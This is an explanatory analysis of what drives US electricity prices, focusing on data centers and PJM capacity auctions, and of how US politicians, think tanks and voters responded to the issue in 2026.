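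There is less evidence that market structure, which Heritage blames, explains high prices. Wiser and colleagues found no consistent link between recent price changes and whether a state belongs to a regional wholesale market or lets customers choose their supplier. Their measures were crude and could have missed smaller effects. Prices in the mid-Atlantic market jumped in 2025, after the study period, largely because of expected demand from data centers.

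*US retail electricity rate trends analysis* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026), a study for the utilities' trade association, also found that recent rate increases came mostly in particular regions. California and the Northeast account for much of the rise in the national average, according to The Regulatory Review's account of the study in *A Closer Look at U.S. Electricity Rate Trends* (2026).

*Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, extends the data through 2025. Millican and colleagues' summary of what raised prices that year lists fuel and wholesale power as a main factor in 21 states, distribution in 16, new generation and transmission in 11 each, and storm repairs in nine. Renewable standards aren't in the summary.

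### Price levels, price increases and bills

A policy can explain a recent price increase without explaining why a state was already expensive. California's average price rose by 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation from 2019 to 2024, to about 27 cents. So in 2019, before most of the wildfire spending reached bills, the price was about 21 cents in today's money, already some 8 cents above the national average. Wildfires are the main reason for California's recent increase, but they don't explain most of its gap with other states.

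The same distinction weakens Heritage's argument. By its own figures, electricity in the most expensive states cost twice as much as in the cheapest in 2004, when many states had not yet adopted a renewable standard and early targets were low. By 2024 it cost 2.6 times as much. If the price in the cheapest states were 10 cents in both years, the gap would have grown from 10 cents to 16, and later climate policies could explain only some of the additional 6 cents.

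The averages in *Blue States, High Rates* also depend on who buys the electricity, because factories usually pay less than homes. Two states could both charge homes 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and factories 8 cents. If homes used half the electricity in one state and 80% in the other, the averages would be 12 cents and 14.4 cents. This effect makes Florida look more expensive than it is, because homes use 54% of its electricity, the highest share in the country.

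Household bills depend on use as well as price. A household that uses 600 kWh a month at 25 cents per kWh pays $150, about the same as one that uses 1,150 kWh at 13 cents. In Florida, nearly every home has air conditioning and about 90% use electricity for heating, so a low price doesn't guarantee a low bill. High prices can still hurt households with smaller bills elsewhere, since some use less electricity only because they can't afford more, and others pay separately for gas or oil heating.

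### How much of the gap is left?

Applying Berkeley Lab's average effects to Rhodium's solar figures through 2025 gives a rough estimate for the two states with the most rooftop solar growth. The calculation uses 4 cents as a middle estimate for California's wildfire costs.

| Cents per kWh | California | Maine |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the US average | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Rooftop solar growth since 2019 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
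| Renewable standard, average effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wildfires or storms | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Left unexplained | 7.3 | 3.8 |

In this calculation, climate policies account for about a sixth of California's gap and a third of Maine's. Both shares could be too low because they leave out policies' effects before 2019 and the cost of carbon permits, which Berkeley Lab didn't test separately. Maine's renewable standard also probably costs more than the average, and California's solar costs are likely to be higher than the national estimate implies because its retail prices are so high. The larger solar estimate that Rhodium cites would raise both shares considerably.

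Even by the Chicago estimate, renewable standards alone would explain only about a third of the 7-cent price gap between blue and red states. The estimated increase of 1.9 cents after 12 years is worth about 2.5 cents in 2025 money. The standards would explain less than a third in practice, because some red states, including Texas, Missouri and North Carolina, have adopted them too.

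## Have data centers raised household power bills?

Data centers have raised household power bills since June 2025 in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market in all or parts of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. There is little sign of a general effect elsewhere, and up to 2024 prices mostly rose less in states where demand grew faster. In March 2026 the Institute for Energy Research (2026), which blames expensive power on state climate policies, said that data centers "are simply not causing higher electricity rates". Its evidence is too weak to support this claim, though some of it is consistent with better studies.

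### Two opposite effects

A utility's poles, wires and substations cost about the same whether customers use a lot of electricity or a little. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 TWh, so customers pay an average of 5 cents per kWh for it. Then new data centers add 5 TWh of demand.

1. If the network has room to spare, serving them might add only $100 million a year. The total of $1.1 billion, spread over 25 TWh, comes to 4.4 cents per kWh.
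2. If the utility has to build new lines and substations, they might add $500 million a year. The total of $1.5 billion comes to 6 cents per kWh.

A household that uses 10,500 kWh a year would save $63 in the first case and pay $105 more in the second. Its bill would not change if the new demand cost $250 million to serve, or 5 cents per kWh, the same rate as existing demand.

This assumes that everyone pays the same rate. In the expensive case, the data centers would pay $300 million of the $500 million in costs they add, and other customers would pay the remaining $200 million. A regulator could instead charge the data centers the full $500 million, or 10 cents per kWh, and everyone else would still pay 5 cents.

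The savings can be large where there is spare capacity. Recovering the cost of building power plants and networks usually makes up 40-60% of a power system's total costs, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), an April special report separate from *Electricity 2026*.

A state's average price can also fall without anyone paying less. Large customers usually pay less per kWh than homes, partly because they connect to high-voltage lines and use little of the local network. If a state sells 20 TWh at an average of 14 cents per kWh and data centers then buy another 5 TWh at 8 cents, the average drops to 12.8 cents even though households pay the same as before.

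### How a shortage reaches every customer

Customers in PJM also pay for generating capacity, which is power plants' promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys most of it in auctions, each for a year starting on 1 June. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. All accepted plants receive the same price, which rises steeply when supply is short.

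Suppose, with invented numbers, that PJM needs 95 GW of capacity at a price of $50 per megawatt per day, which comes to $1.7 billion a year. Data centers then raise the need to 100 GW, and the price rises to $300, bringing the annual bill to about $11 billion. Demand rose by 5%, but the total cost rose more than sixfold, and the original customers now pay $10.4 billion for the same 95 GW.

Those customers pay roughly the same whether or not the data centers are in their own state. Their bills can rise before the data centers are built, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. High prices should eventually attract new power plants and bring the price down again, but until the plants open, customers pay more for no additional supply.

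Extra demand also raises the hourly price of electricity itself when it brings more expensive plants into use.

### IER's comparison of the states

IER's *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?*, by Pyle and Simmons, compares EIA data on each state's electricity prices and sales with the number of data centers in the state in 2025. The paper is a sequel to *Blue States, High Rates*.

| Test | Result | p-value |
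|---|---|---|
| Number of data centers and price in 2025 | Correlation of −0.053 | 0.72 |
| Price in 2025, ten states with the most data centers against the rest | 14.46 against 14.39 cents | Not given |
| Price increase 2015-2025, same groups | 36.3% against 28.1% | 0.144 |
| Price increase 2021-2025, same groups | 26.5% against 21.1% | 0.228 |
| Number of data centers and price increase 2021-2025 | Correlation of 0.128 | 0.374 |
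| The same, using each state's rank | Correlation of 0.247 | 0.083 |

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly, −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means no such relation. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no relation. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and none of these results has one.

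Pyle and Simmons conclude that the data "firmly rejects" the idea that data centers drive up prices. But a test can also come out this way because it is too weak to find an effect. A 95% confidence interval shows which correlations would be reasonably compatible with the main result of −0.053:

1. The standard method, the Fisher transformation, first converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which here is also −0.053.
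2. With 50 states, the standard error is 1 ÷ √(50 − 3), or 0.146.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.339 and 0.233.
4. Converting these back gives a range of about −0.33 to 0.23.

The result is therefore compatible with either moderately lower or moderately higher prices in states with many data centers. If prices have a standard deviation of 5 cents per kWh across the states (an assumed figure), a correlation of 0.23 would mean that a state one standard deviation above average in data centers had a price about 1.2 cents higher, or about $120 a year for a household using 10,500 kWh. A true correlation would have to be about 0.39 for a test with 50 states to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

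The results for price increases are weak evidence against IER's conclusion. Over the decade, prices rose 8.2 percentage points more in the ten leading states than elsewhere. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 19 points for that difference.

The rank correlation of 0.247 is the paper's strongest sign of a link. Pyle and Simmons discount it because the ordinary correlation is weaker. But Virginia has far more data centers than any other state, and one extreme case can largely determine an ordinary correlation. Using ranks limits Virginia's influence, so the rank correlation is arguably the better measure here. The result is still only suggestive, especially because it is the strongest from several tests.

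### What the count leaves out

The paper has other problems that a larger sample would not solve. Its count of data centers ignores how much power each one draws, so a 5 MW data center counts as much as Meta's planned 1 GW Prometheus campus, which would draw 200 times the power. Meta's Hyperion campus would need 5 GW, which Rivera Rivota and colleagues compare with the 4.5 GW capacity of all the power plants in New Hampshire. The count also doesn't adjust for the size of the state or show how many of the buildings are new.

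Data centers also tend to go where power is cheap, as Pyle and Simmons point out. They use this to explain the lack of a correlation, but it also makes their test of price levels nearly useless. If a state with a price of 10 cents attracted so many data centers that its price rose to 12 cents, its power would still be cheaper than average, and under their test the state would count as evidence that data centers don't raise prices.

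Costs that cross state lines are even harder to detect by comparing states' data center counts. For example, if one state has 100 data centers and another in the same capacity market has none, but the data centers raise the price by 2 cents in both, comparing the two states shows no effect. The counts also leave out planned data centers, which account for nearly half of recent capacity costs in PJM.

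The paper appears to use the average price for all customers, since US households paid about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. It therefore doesn't directly test household prices. It attributes the differences between states mostly to state policies but doesn't measure any policy.

### Growth and prices before 2025

The paper's strongest result concerns growth in electricity sales, not the number of data centers. Prices rose by an average of 20.0% from 2015 to 2025 in the half of states where sales grew faster, and by 39.4% in the other half. The correlation between sales growth and price increases was −0.71, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pyle and Simmons's explanation is that higher sales spread fixed costs more widely.

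(Their table of five growth groups has the wrong labels. States in the group labeled 0-5% had average growth of −0.9%, and North Dakota's 67% lies outside the top group's range of 25-53%. The averages still show the same pattern.)

Spreading costs is a reasonable explanation, but it probably isn't the only one. High prices also make customers use less and encourage factories to open elsewhere. California and Maine, where sales fell most, had other reasons for high prices, including wildfires in California and storms in Maine. Rooftop solar also reduced their utilities' sales. Given these other factors, the fall in sales doesn't show that adding a data center to California would have prevented its price increases.

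Other researchers have found the same general pattern. Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, whose regression also included renewable standards and wildfires, found that demand growth from 2019 to 2024 tended to reduce a state's average price. The Washington Examiner's *Price shock* reported their warning that this might not continue. The IEA compared US states with European and Asian countries over the same years and found only a weak relation between demand and prices. US states with more demand growth generally did not have larger price increases.

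Rivera Rivota and colleagues, in their June 2026 literature review for Columbia University, give the main reason for the US pattern. Most recent spending on power lines went to repairing and replacing old equipment, which utilities would have had to do anyway. More sales meant more customers to share that cost. (Google's charitable arm supported the review, and Google is a major owner of data centers, but the review includes plenty of evidence unfavorable to the industry.)

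Households have benefited less from load growth than customers as a whole. In North Dakota, the average price for all customers fell by 26% after inflation from 2019 to 2025, the largest drop in the country, but the household price fell by only 9%, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. (Their report also gives the overall drop as 1%, which must be a mistake, because the price fell 7% even before adjusting for inflation.) Much of North Dakota's growth came from oil and gas operations, so the state is a better example of load growth in general than of data center growth. Nationally, household prices rose by 27% from 2019 to 2024 and business prices by 19%, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

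One study in the Columbia review found that very large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than it cost to serve them. For a typical 100 MW data center, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025.

That benefit is real but small. A data center of this kind running at an average of 80% of its maximum uses 0.7 TWh a year. Seven of them would use roughly the 5 TWh in the example above and pay a combined surplus of about $24 million. Spread over 20 TWh of other sales, that surplus comes to 0.12 cents per kWh, or $13 a year for a household, compared with $63 in the example.

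The same study estimates that each gigawatt of new data centers could cut household bills by 1-2% at PG&E, a California utility whose grid runs at 45% of its capacity. Extrapolated to all 10 GW in PG&E's pipeline, the savings could exceed 10%. That figure may be too high, because later data centers may need new lines once earlier ones have used the grid's spare capacity.

### The capacity bill in PJM

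PJM's capacity price rose more than elevenfold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2026/27. The prices in the table come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The household column assumes that a home accounts for 3 kW of peak demand and that its supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price.

| Year from 1 June | Price per megawatt per day | Cost to the household per year | Cost attributed to data centers |
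|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 | $6.3 billion |

The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The company estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centers. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that these estimates total $29.4 billion for the four auctions, or 46% of their $63.6 billion cost. By this estimate, the cost without data centers would have been $34.2 billion, so data centers raised it by 86%. The 2025/26 figure comes from S&P Global (2026), and the 2026/27 figure is the total minus the figures for the other three auctions.

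Most of this money was for data centers that did not yet exist. They accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction, according to Utility Dive. Across the first three auctions, forecast growth beyond existing data centers cost $21.3 billion, over 90% of the amount attributed to data centers.

The attributed cost falls from one auction to the next even though forecast demand keeps rising. A temporary price cap probably explains part of this, because extra demand can't push the price above it. Without the cap, one auction would have cleared at nearly $530, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

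The higher prices reached customers in June 2025. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues name them as a main reason why average inflation-adjusted prices rose that year by 12% in New Jersey and 9% in Pennsylvania and Maryland. The Washington Examiner cites August figures that fit this explanation. Prices were up 13% from a year earlier in Virginia, 16% in Illinois and 12% in Ohio, but only about 4% in Texas. All four states have many data centers, but Texas has its own grid and no capacity market. One month's figures can't rule out other causes, such as gas prices.

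### How much of it is the data centers' fault?

Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge* quotes a report in which the monitor calls data center growth "the primary reason" for the state of the capacity market. PJM bought 6.5 GW less than it needed for 2027/28, and its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the gap to supply chain problems as well as surging data center demand.

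Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that the design of PJM's auction is the main reason bills in the region have risen by about 20%. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the US grid.

Both sides could be largely right. The IEA lists several supply-side problems, including long connection queues and a rule change that reduced how much capacity some gas plants could count. It also reports the monitor's own finding that PJM introduced a new market design before fully testing it.

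When supply is tight, two causes can each account for most of the same cost. Suppose the price is $300, but would be $50 with either fewer data centers or looser rules for gas plants. Either change alone would save $250. Both estimates are correct, but they add up to $500, twice the actual increase. The monitor's 46% is therefore a good estimate of what customers would have saved without data centers, but other causes may explain more than the remaining 54%.

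The totals also overstate what customers pay. They are the auction price multiplied by all the capacity, but some utilities avoid that price because they own their plants or have long-term contracts, as Power Magazine explains. Data centers and other businesses pay part of the remaining cost.

Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen by 46% to $56.7 billion in 2026 figures. Data centers' 9% share is about $5.1 billion. Even if all of that were new, it would explain less than a third of the roughly $18 billion increase.

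These figures give two rough estimates of what data centers add to a household's monthly bill. If data centers account for 46% of the $360 capacity cost in 2026/27, they add about $14 a month. At the national average share, generation makes up about $87 of a $150 bill, and 9% of that is about $8. Neither estimate measures actual bills, but both suggest that data centers add a noticeable amount to many PJM households' bills without accounting for most of the total.

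### Costs near the data centers

State averages can also hide effects within a state. Wholesale prices differ from place to place because crowded transmission lines prevent cheap power from reaching some areas. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that compared places near data centers with places more than 150 miles away. It linked being near a data center to increases of up to 20% in local wholesale prices.

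A 20% increase in a wholesale price of 5 cents per kWh adds 1 cent, or about $105 a year for a household that pays the full increase. Many households don't, because utilities commonly charge the same rate across a large area. A data center's neighbors therefore pay less of the increase, and people who live far away pay some of it.

Customers share the cost of new transmission lines in the same way. In 2024, customers in seven PJM states took on $4.3 billion in charges for transmission projects that data centers needed, according to another analysis in the Columbia review. If utilities recover this money over decades, as they normally do with lines, only a small part has reached bills. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues expect customers across PJM to help pay for lines being developed for northern Virginia, even those needed only for data centers there.

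Some utilities offer data centers discounts under confidential contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a given data center pays the full cost of serving it or other customers cover part of that cost.

### The IEA's conditions

The IEA concludes that demand growth need not raise prices if utilities anticipate it, build in time and divide the costs clearly, and if data centers can adjust their demand. The report's news release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, makes the same finding conditional on the right policies and infrastructure investment. People who quote only the claim that prices need not rise leave out the conditions, which are the part of the finding that matters most in PJM.

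The most obvious difficulty is that developers build data centers much faster than utilities can add power lines and plants. In PJM's capacity auction for 2028/29, forecast peak demand was about 2 GW higher than in the previous auction, but only 0.5 GW of new or upgraded capacity won a contract, according to Power Magazine. The State of New Jersey found that investors hesitate to build new capacity because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

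Steady demand should help keep prices down. The IEA compares it to a busy air route, where reliable passenger numbers let the airline lower its average fare. Data centers' average demand is 75-90% of their peak, making them much steadier users of power than homes. But they still add to demand when the grid is busiest.

Suppose a system averages 60 GW and peaks at 100 GW, so it uses 60% of its peak capacity on average. Data centers add 8 GW on average and 10 GW at the peak. The system then averages 68 GW and peaks at 110 GW, which raises the share of peak capacity it uses to only 62%. If the data centers switched to their own batteries at the peak, the system would still need only 100 GW and would use 68% of it on average.

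The IEA estimates that existing power systems could accommodate all the data centers it expects through 2035 if the centers reduced their demand for 0.1-1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. Operators have little financial reason to do so, since electricity is a small part of their costs and idle computer chips are expensive. Offering them faster grid connections would probably be more persuasive than paying them.

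Data centers also tend to reserve more power than they use. One might reserve 100 MW, peak at 50 MW and average 40 MW. Its demand would be steady, averaging 80% of its peak, but it would use on average only 40% of the capacity that the utility may have built for it.

### What may happen by 2030

The conditions that kept prices down before 2025 are weakening. New gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost about $1,000 to $1,400 per kilowatt, while those due in 2030 cost $2,000 to $2,500, according to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues. Orders for plants to power data centers have contributed to the increase, which utilities elsewhere also pay. In the earlier example, new demand is becoming more likely to cost over 5 cents per kWh to serve.

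The same report models a case in which data centers grow faster than expected and use 14% of US electricity in 2030 instead of 10%. In that case, commercial customers' rates are about 3% lower than in the baseline by 2035, but household bills are about 3% higher, or $4.50 a month on a $150 bill. Most of that shift would not show up in an average over all customers.

Traders in Texas don't appear to expect a lasting shortage. The IEA found that in March 2026, prices for electricity delivered there through 2030 were fairly flat apart from seasonal changes, probably because companies are adding solar, wind and batteries quickly. But these prices reflect current expectations, and few people trade power that far ahead. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues cite an extreme case in which demand grows twice as fast as forecast, which could raise the Texas wholesale price by almost 80% in 2027.

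In PJM, the effect on bills depends heavily on forecasts of data centers that may never open. PJM cut its near-term forecast of peak demand by 2.6% in January 2026, partly because it checked proposed projects more strictly. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. Earlier auctions have already set high capacity prices through May 2029.

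## What did US politicians do with the forecast and the cost issue?

US politicians made data centers and power bills a major issue in 2026, but there is little sign that they used *Electricity 2026* to do it. Web searches found no member of Congress, federal agency or governor citing it. Such searches often miss written testimony and agency footnotes, so a citation may exist.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), a guide for members of Congress dated 1 September, cites the IEA in only one of its 82 footnotes, and that footnote refers to the 2025 study *Energy and AI*, not *Electricity 2026*. The guide takes its main forecasts from American sources. A Department of Energy study put US data centers' consumption at 192 TWh in 2024 and projected 521-843 TWh in 2030, an increase of 55-109 TWh a year. The IEA's February forecast implies an increase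 of about 43 TWh a year. At that pace, consumption would rise from 192 TWh in 2024 to about 450 TWh in 2030, well below the department's range, so politicians who wanted an alarming figure could find a higher one in a US source.

The guide also warns that such projections may be too high. It cites an analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only about 50-60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

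### The administration's quarrel with the IEA

The Trump administration paid attention to the IEA for other reasons. In July 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Bloomberg that the agency's modeling of a peak in fossil fuel use was "total nonsense", according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). Wright said the US, which pays 14% of the agency's budget, would either reform the agency or withdraw.

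That November, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* included a "current policies" scenario for the first time since 2020. The Washington Examiner's *The International Energy Agency gets realistic* credited Wright for the change. The IEA denied acting under US pressure and said its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. Both explanations could be true, since the United States is one of those governments.

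On 17 February, 11 days after the IEA published *Electricity 2026*, Wright renewed the US threat to leave the agency. Ahead of a meeting of energy ministers in Paris, he said the US was "definitely not satisfied" and that the agency had to complete reforms to keep it as a long-term member, according to Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026). Two days later, the US gave the agency what Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026) called a one-year deadline to stop supporting net-zero goals.

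Wright's own words were less definite. Arab News' *US renews threat to leave IEA* (2026) quotes him as wanting the agency to abandon its net-zero agenda "in the next year or so". AlCircle's *US threatens to leave International Energy Agency over net zero policy* reports that he also said Washington did not intend to leave, and acknowledged a risk that China could come to dominate the agency if the US left.

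The complaint was about long-term scenarios, not *Electricity 2026*, which these news stories do not mention. According to the Washington Examiner's *Chris Wright gives IEA one year to ditch ‘net-zero’ climate agenda*, Wright said, "Every report has a net-zero 2050 case in it." That is not true of *Electricity 2026*, which has a single forecast ending in 2030, with power plant emissions roughly where they are now.

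Wright also put the chance of the world reaching net zero by 2050 at "0.0%". The IEA does not present its scenarios as forecasts, so his objection is weaker than it would be against a forecast. His better argument is that an agency founded for energy security should concentrate on it.

The ministers' meeting ended without a joint declaration for the first time in nine years, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Carbon Brief, a climate news site. The IEA (2026) instead published a summary by the Dutch minister who chaired the meeting, Sophie Hermans. Storrow and Schonhardt (2026), in *A quiet climate retreat at IEA*, counted two mentions of climate change in it. One of them attributes support for the energy transition to a "large majority" of ministers but does not name those who disagreed.

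Politico judged that the US had succeeded in removing climate change from the agency's main priorities, while Reuters reported that European countries had restated their commitment to cleaner fuel. The two accounts are compatible because the US kept climate out of the common text without changing European policy.

Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, said it would keep publishing multiple scenarios but would not say whether net zero would be among them. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports that the next outlook, in November 2026, had five scenarios, four of which showed only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand. Wright's one-year deadline ends in February 2027.

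### Two plans for cheaper power

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, does rely on the IEA. *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* cites the agency's projection that data centers will account for nearly half of US electricity demand growth by 2030. Axios put the same "half" in its first sentence in February, but AFPI takes it from a 2025 publication, as it does all its IEA citations. It also uses the agency's figures to show how heavily China depends on coal.

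In *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, blames high prices on natural gas, rebuilding after disasters, aging grids and forecast demand from data centers. It also criticizes utilities' profits and says the Trump administration is making matters worse by blocking wind and solar projects and keeping expensive coal plants open. The plan's introduction uses demand forecasts from the Rhodium Group and does not mention the IEA.

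| | AFPI | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Main causes of high prices | State policies, renewable mandates, grid spending | Gas, disasters, aging grids, data center demand |
| Data centers' effect so far | Not a major cause | Mostly regional, but spreading |
| Preferred new supply | Gas, coal, nuclear, hydropower, geothermal | Mainly wind, solar and batteries |
| Who pays for data centers' power | The data centers | The data centers |
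| Data centers with their own off-grid power | Encourage them | Avoid an incentive for them |
| Direct help for households | None | A four-year freeze on rates |

AFPI and CAP both cite Berkeley Lab on the causes of high prices, AFPI for grid investment and renewable mandates and CAP for wildfires. According to the Congressional Research Service, grid investment is the main cause in the lab's latest analysis, followed by gas prices, disaster recovery and state energy policies. Each group omits the cause most awkward for the energy sources it favors, which is gas prices for AFPI and state mandates for CAP.

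AFPI bases its case for gas, coal and nuclear plants on how much power a plant can reliably supply when the grid is short of power. Texas planners credited solar farms with between 2% and 36% of their maximum output in risky periods, and wind farms with between 8% and 34%. A 100 MW solar farm might count as only 2 MW on a winter evening. Large data centers run steadily, so AFPI concludes that weather-dependent plants are poorly suited to them. The solar figures are for solar without batteries, however. CAP replies that batteries can supply power in the evening, and says solar and batteries helped prevent blackouts during a California heat wave in September 2022.

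AFPI also rejects a remedy that the IEA favors, which is paying or requiring data centers to cut their demand at peak times. It calls this "suboptimal" as a general solution because it would rather have data centers bring new power plants.

AFPI's estimate of how many power plants AI might need is extreme. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the computing done per watt by about 1.51, so power demand grows by a factor of about 2.19 a year, or more than tenfold in three years. On this basis, AFPI calculates that AI could draw 188 GW in the United States by 2028. At 80% use, that is about 1,300 TWh a year, nearly a third of all US electricity demand in 2025. The Department of Energy found projections of 35-108 GW of additional data center demand by 2030. AFPI sensibly presents its figure as a stress test and not a forecast, since the available power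 limits how many chips companies can run.

CAP's most distinctive proposal is a federal fund that would pay for power system improvements in states that freeze or lower household rates for four years. CAP estimates that households would avoid $129 billion in rate increases, or $921 each, which is about $19 a month. The estimate assumes that rates would otherwise rise almost 18% by the end of the presidential term, so the savings would be smaller if rates rose less. Taxpayers would finance the fund, so part of the cost would move from bills to taxes.

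AFPI favors off-grid data centers because a data center that never connects adds nothing to the cost of the public grid. But it also pays nothing toward the poles and wires that everyone else must maintain, so households lose the chance to share those costs with a large new customer. AFPI wants stricter rules for data centers that build their own plants but stay connected, requiring them to pay for the upgrades they cause and post collateral in case the project shrinks or fails.

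### Making data centers pay

On 4 March 2026, President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need and pay the full cost of the infrastructure. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI reportedly signed. By August, the administration counted over 300 organizations, including utilities and states. The Congressional Research Service points out that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

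Even a company that keeps this promise could raise other people's bills. In the earlier invented capacity auction, data centers pushed the price from $50 to $300 per megawatt per day. They could pay the full price for their own 5 GW, about $550 million a year, and still leave the original customers $8.7 billion a year worse off. If the data centers had brought 5 GW of new plants that ran reliably at peak times, the price could have stayed at $50. New supply protects other customers, so a promise to "buy" power is much weaker than a promise to "build" it unless the purchase leads to a new plant. AFPI's plan addresses this by calling for "additive" supply from connected data centers. It also calls for states to turn the pledge into binding contracts, with minimum payments even if a data center uses less power than it ordered.

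Federal regulators have moved more slowly. In October 2025, Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to start writing rules for connecting large electricity users. In June 2026, the commission ordered the regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to show that their rules for such users were adequate or propose new ones. The order covers how and on what terms data centers connect, but states still approve most of what households pay.

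Members of Congress had introduced at least a dozen bills by September to make large electricity users cover their costs or to stop those costs from reaching other customers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved one of them, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), on 21 July. Another bill would require data centers to generate their own electricity, with a set share from clean sources.

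States can act more directly because they regulate utilities. Many legislatures have considered or passed laws to stop data centers from shifting costs to other customers, and some regulators have created separate rate classes for large users. A 2025 Texas law requires data centers to join demand-reduction programs and to be disconnected first in a shortage. Michigan's governor asked developers for voluntary commitments instead.

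The Congressional Research Service's account does not link these measures to *Electricity 2026*. Wright's directive and the Texas law came before the report, so it cannot have prompted them. Rising bills and local opposition are enough to explain the later measures.

### Pausing construction

Two bills in Congress (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) would halt data center construction nationwide until laws prevent it from raising other customers' electricity costs. The guide records no committee action on either bill.

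On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect customers, the grid and the environment.

Three weeks later, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause until officials have audited every data center advancing through the state grid operator's connection process. Abbott said he wanted to keep the grid stable. The audit addresses the problem of developers requesting connections for projects they may never build. *Electricity 2026* describes this problem, but Abbott did not need the report to know about it. Texas could come out of the pause with a shorter queue and build faster, while New York's pause is more likely to end in stricter conditions.

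### The votes of 3 November

Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that by August, local opposition to data centers had "transformed the midterm election landscape" and brought Trump to the industry's defense. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

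Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on election day. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 45, based on a consultancy's data. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers the whole year up to 13 November. All three sources report only one result in the industry's favor.

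CNBC described the 41 measures as restrictions on construction, but some were proposals to support or allow data centers. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters in Illinois and New Jersey rejected advisory questions in favor of data centers, and that a Nevada community refused to allow them in one area. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities banned data centers outright, and four banned those using more than 25 MW. A 25 MW data center running at 80% of its maximum would use as much electricity as about 17,000 average households. A Wisconsin measure requires only that voters approve developments costing more than $450 million.

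Mahoney (2026) goes too far in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere but Harwood, North Dakota, banned construction or halted all planned facilities, because an advisory vote doesn't halt anything by itself. The majorities are still impressive. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across the measures opposed data center development. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the initiatives on the ballot.

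Harwood, North Dakota, is a weak exception. Its residents voted 325 to 105 against a proposal to require independent reviews, public hearings and written findings before the city approved large industrial projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the proposal would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, also disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

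It is hard to say how much of the opposition came from electricity bills. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. But Trapnell also lists water use, noise and land among voters' worries, and a ballot result doesn't show which worries motivated voters.

A local ban can keep a data center's noise and traffic out of a town, but it does much less to hold down electricity bills, particularly in Ohio, which belongs to the PJM market. If a developer moves a banned data center to another town in that market, the Ohio town still pays the higher capacity price. Bans would lower that price only if they reduced the total number of data centers in PJM or delayed them until new power plants open.

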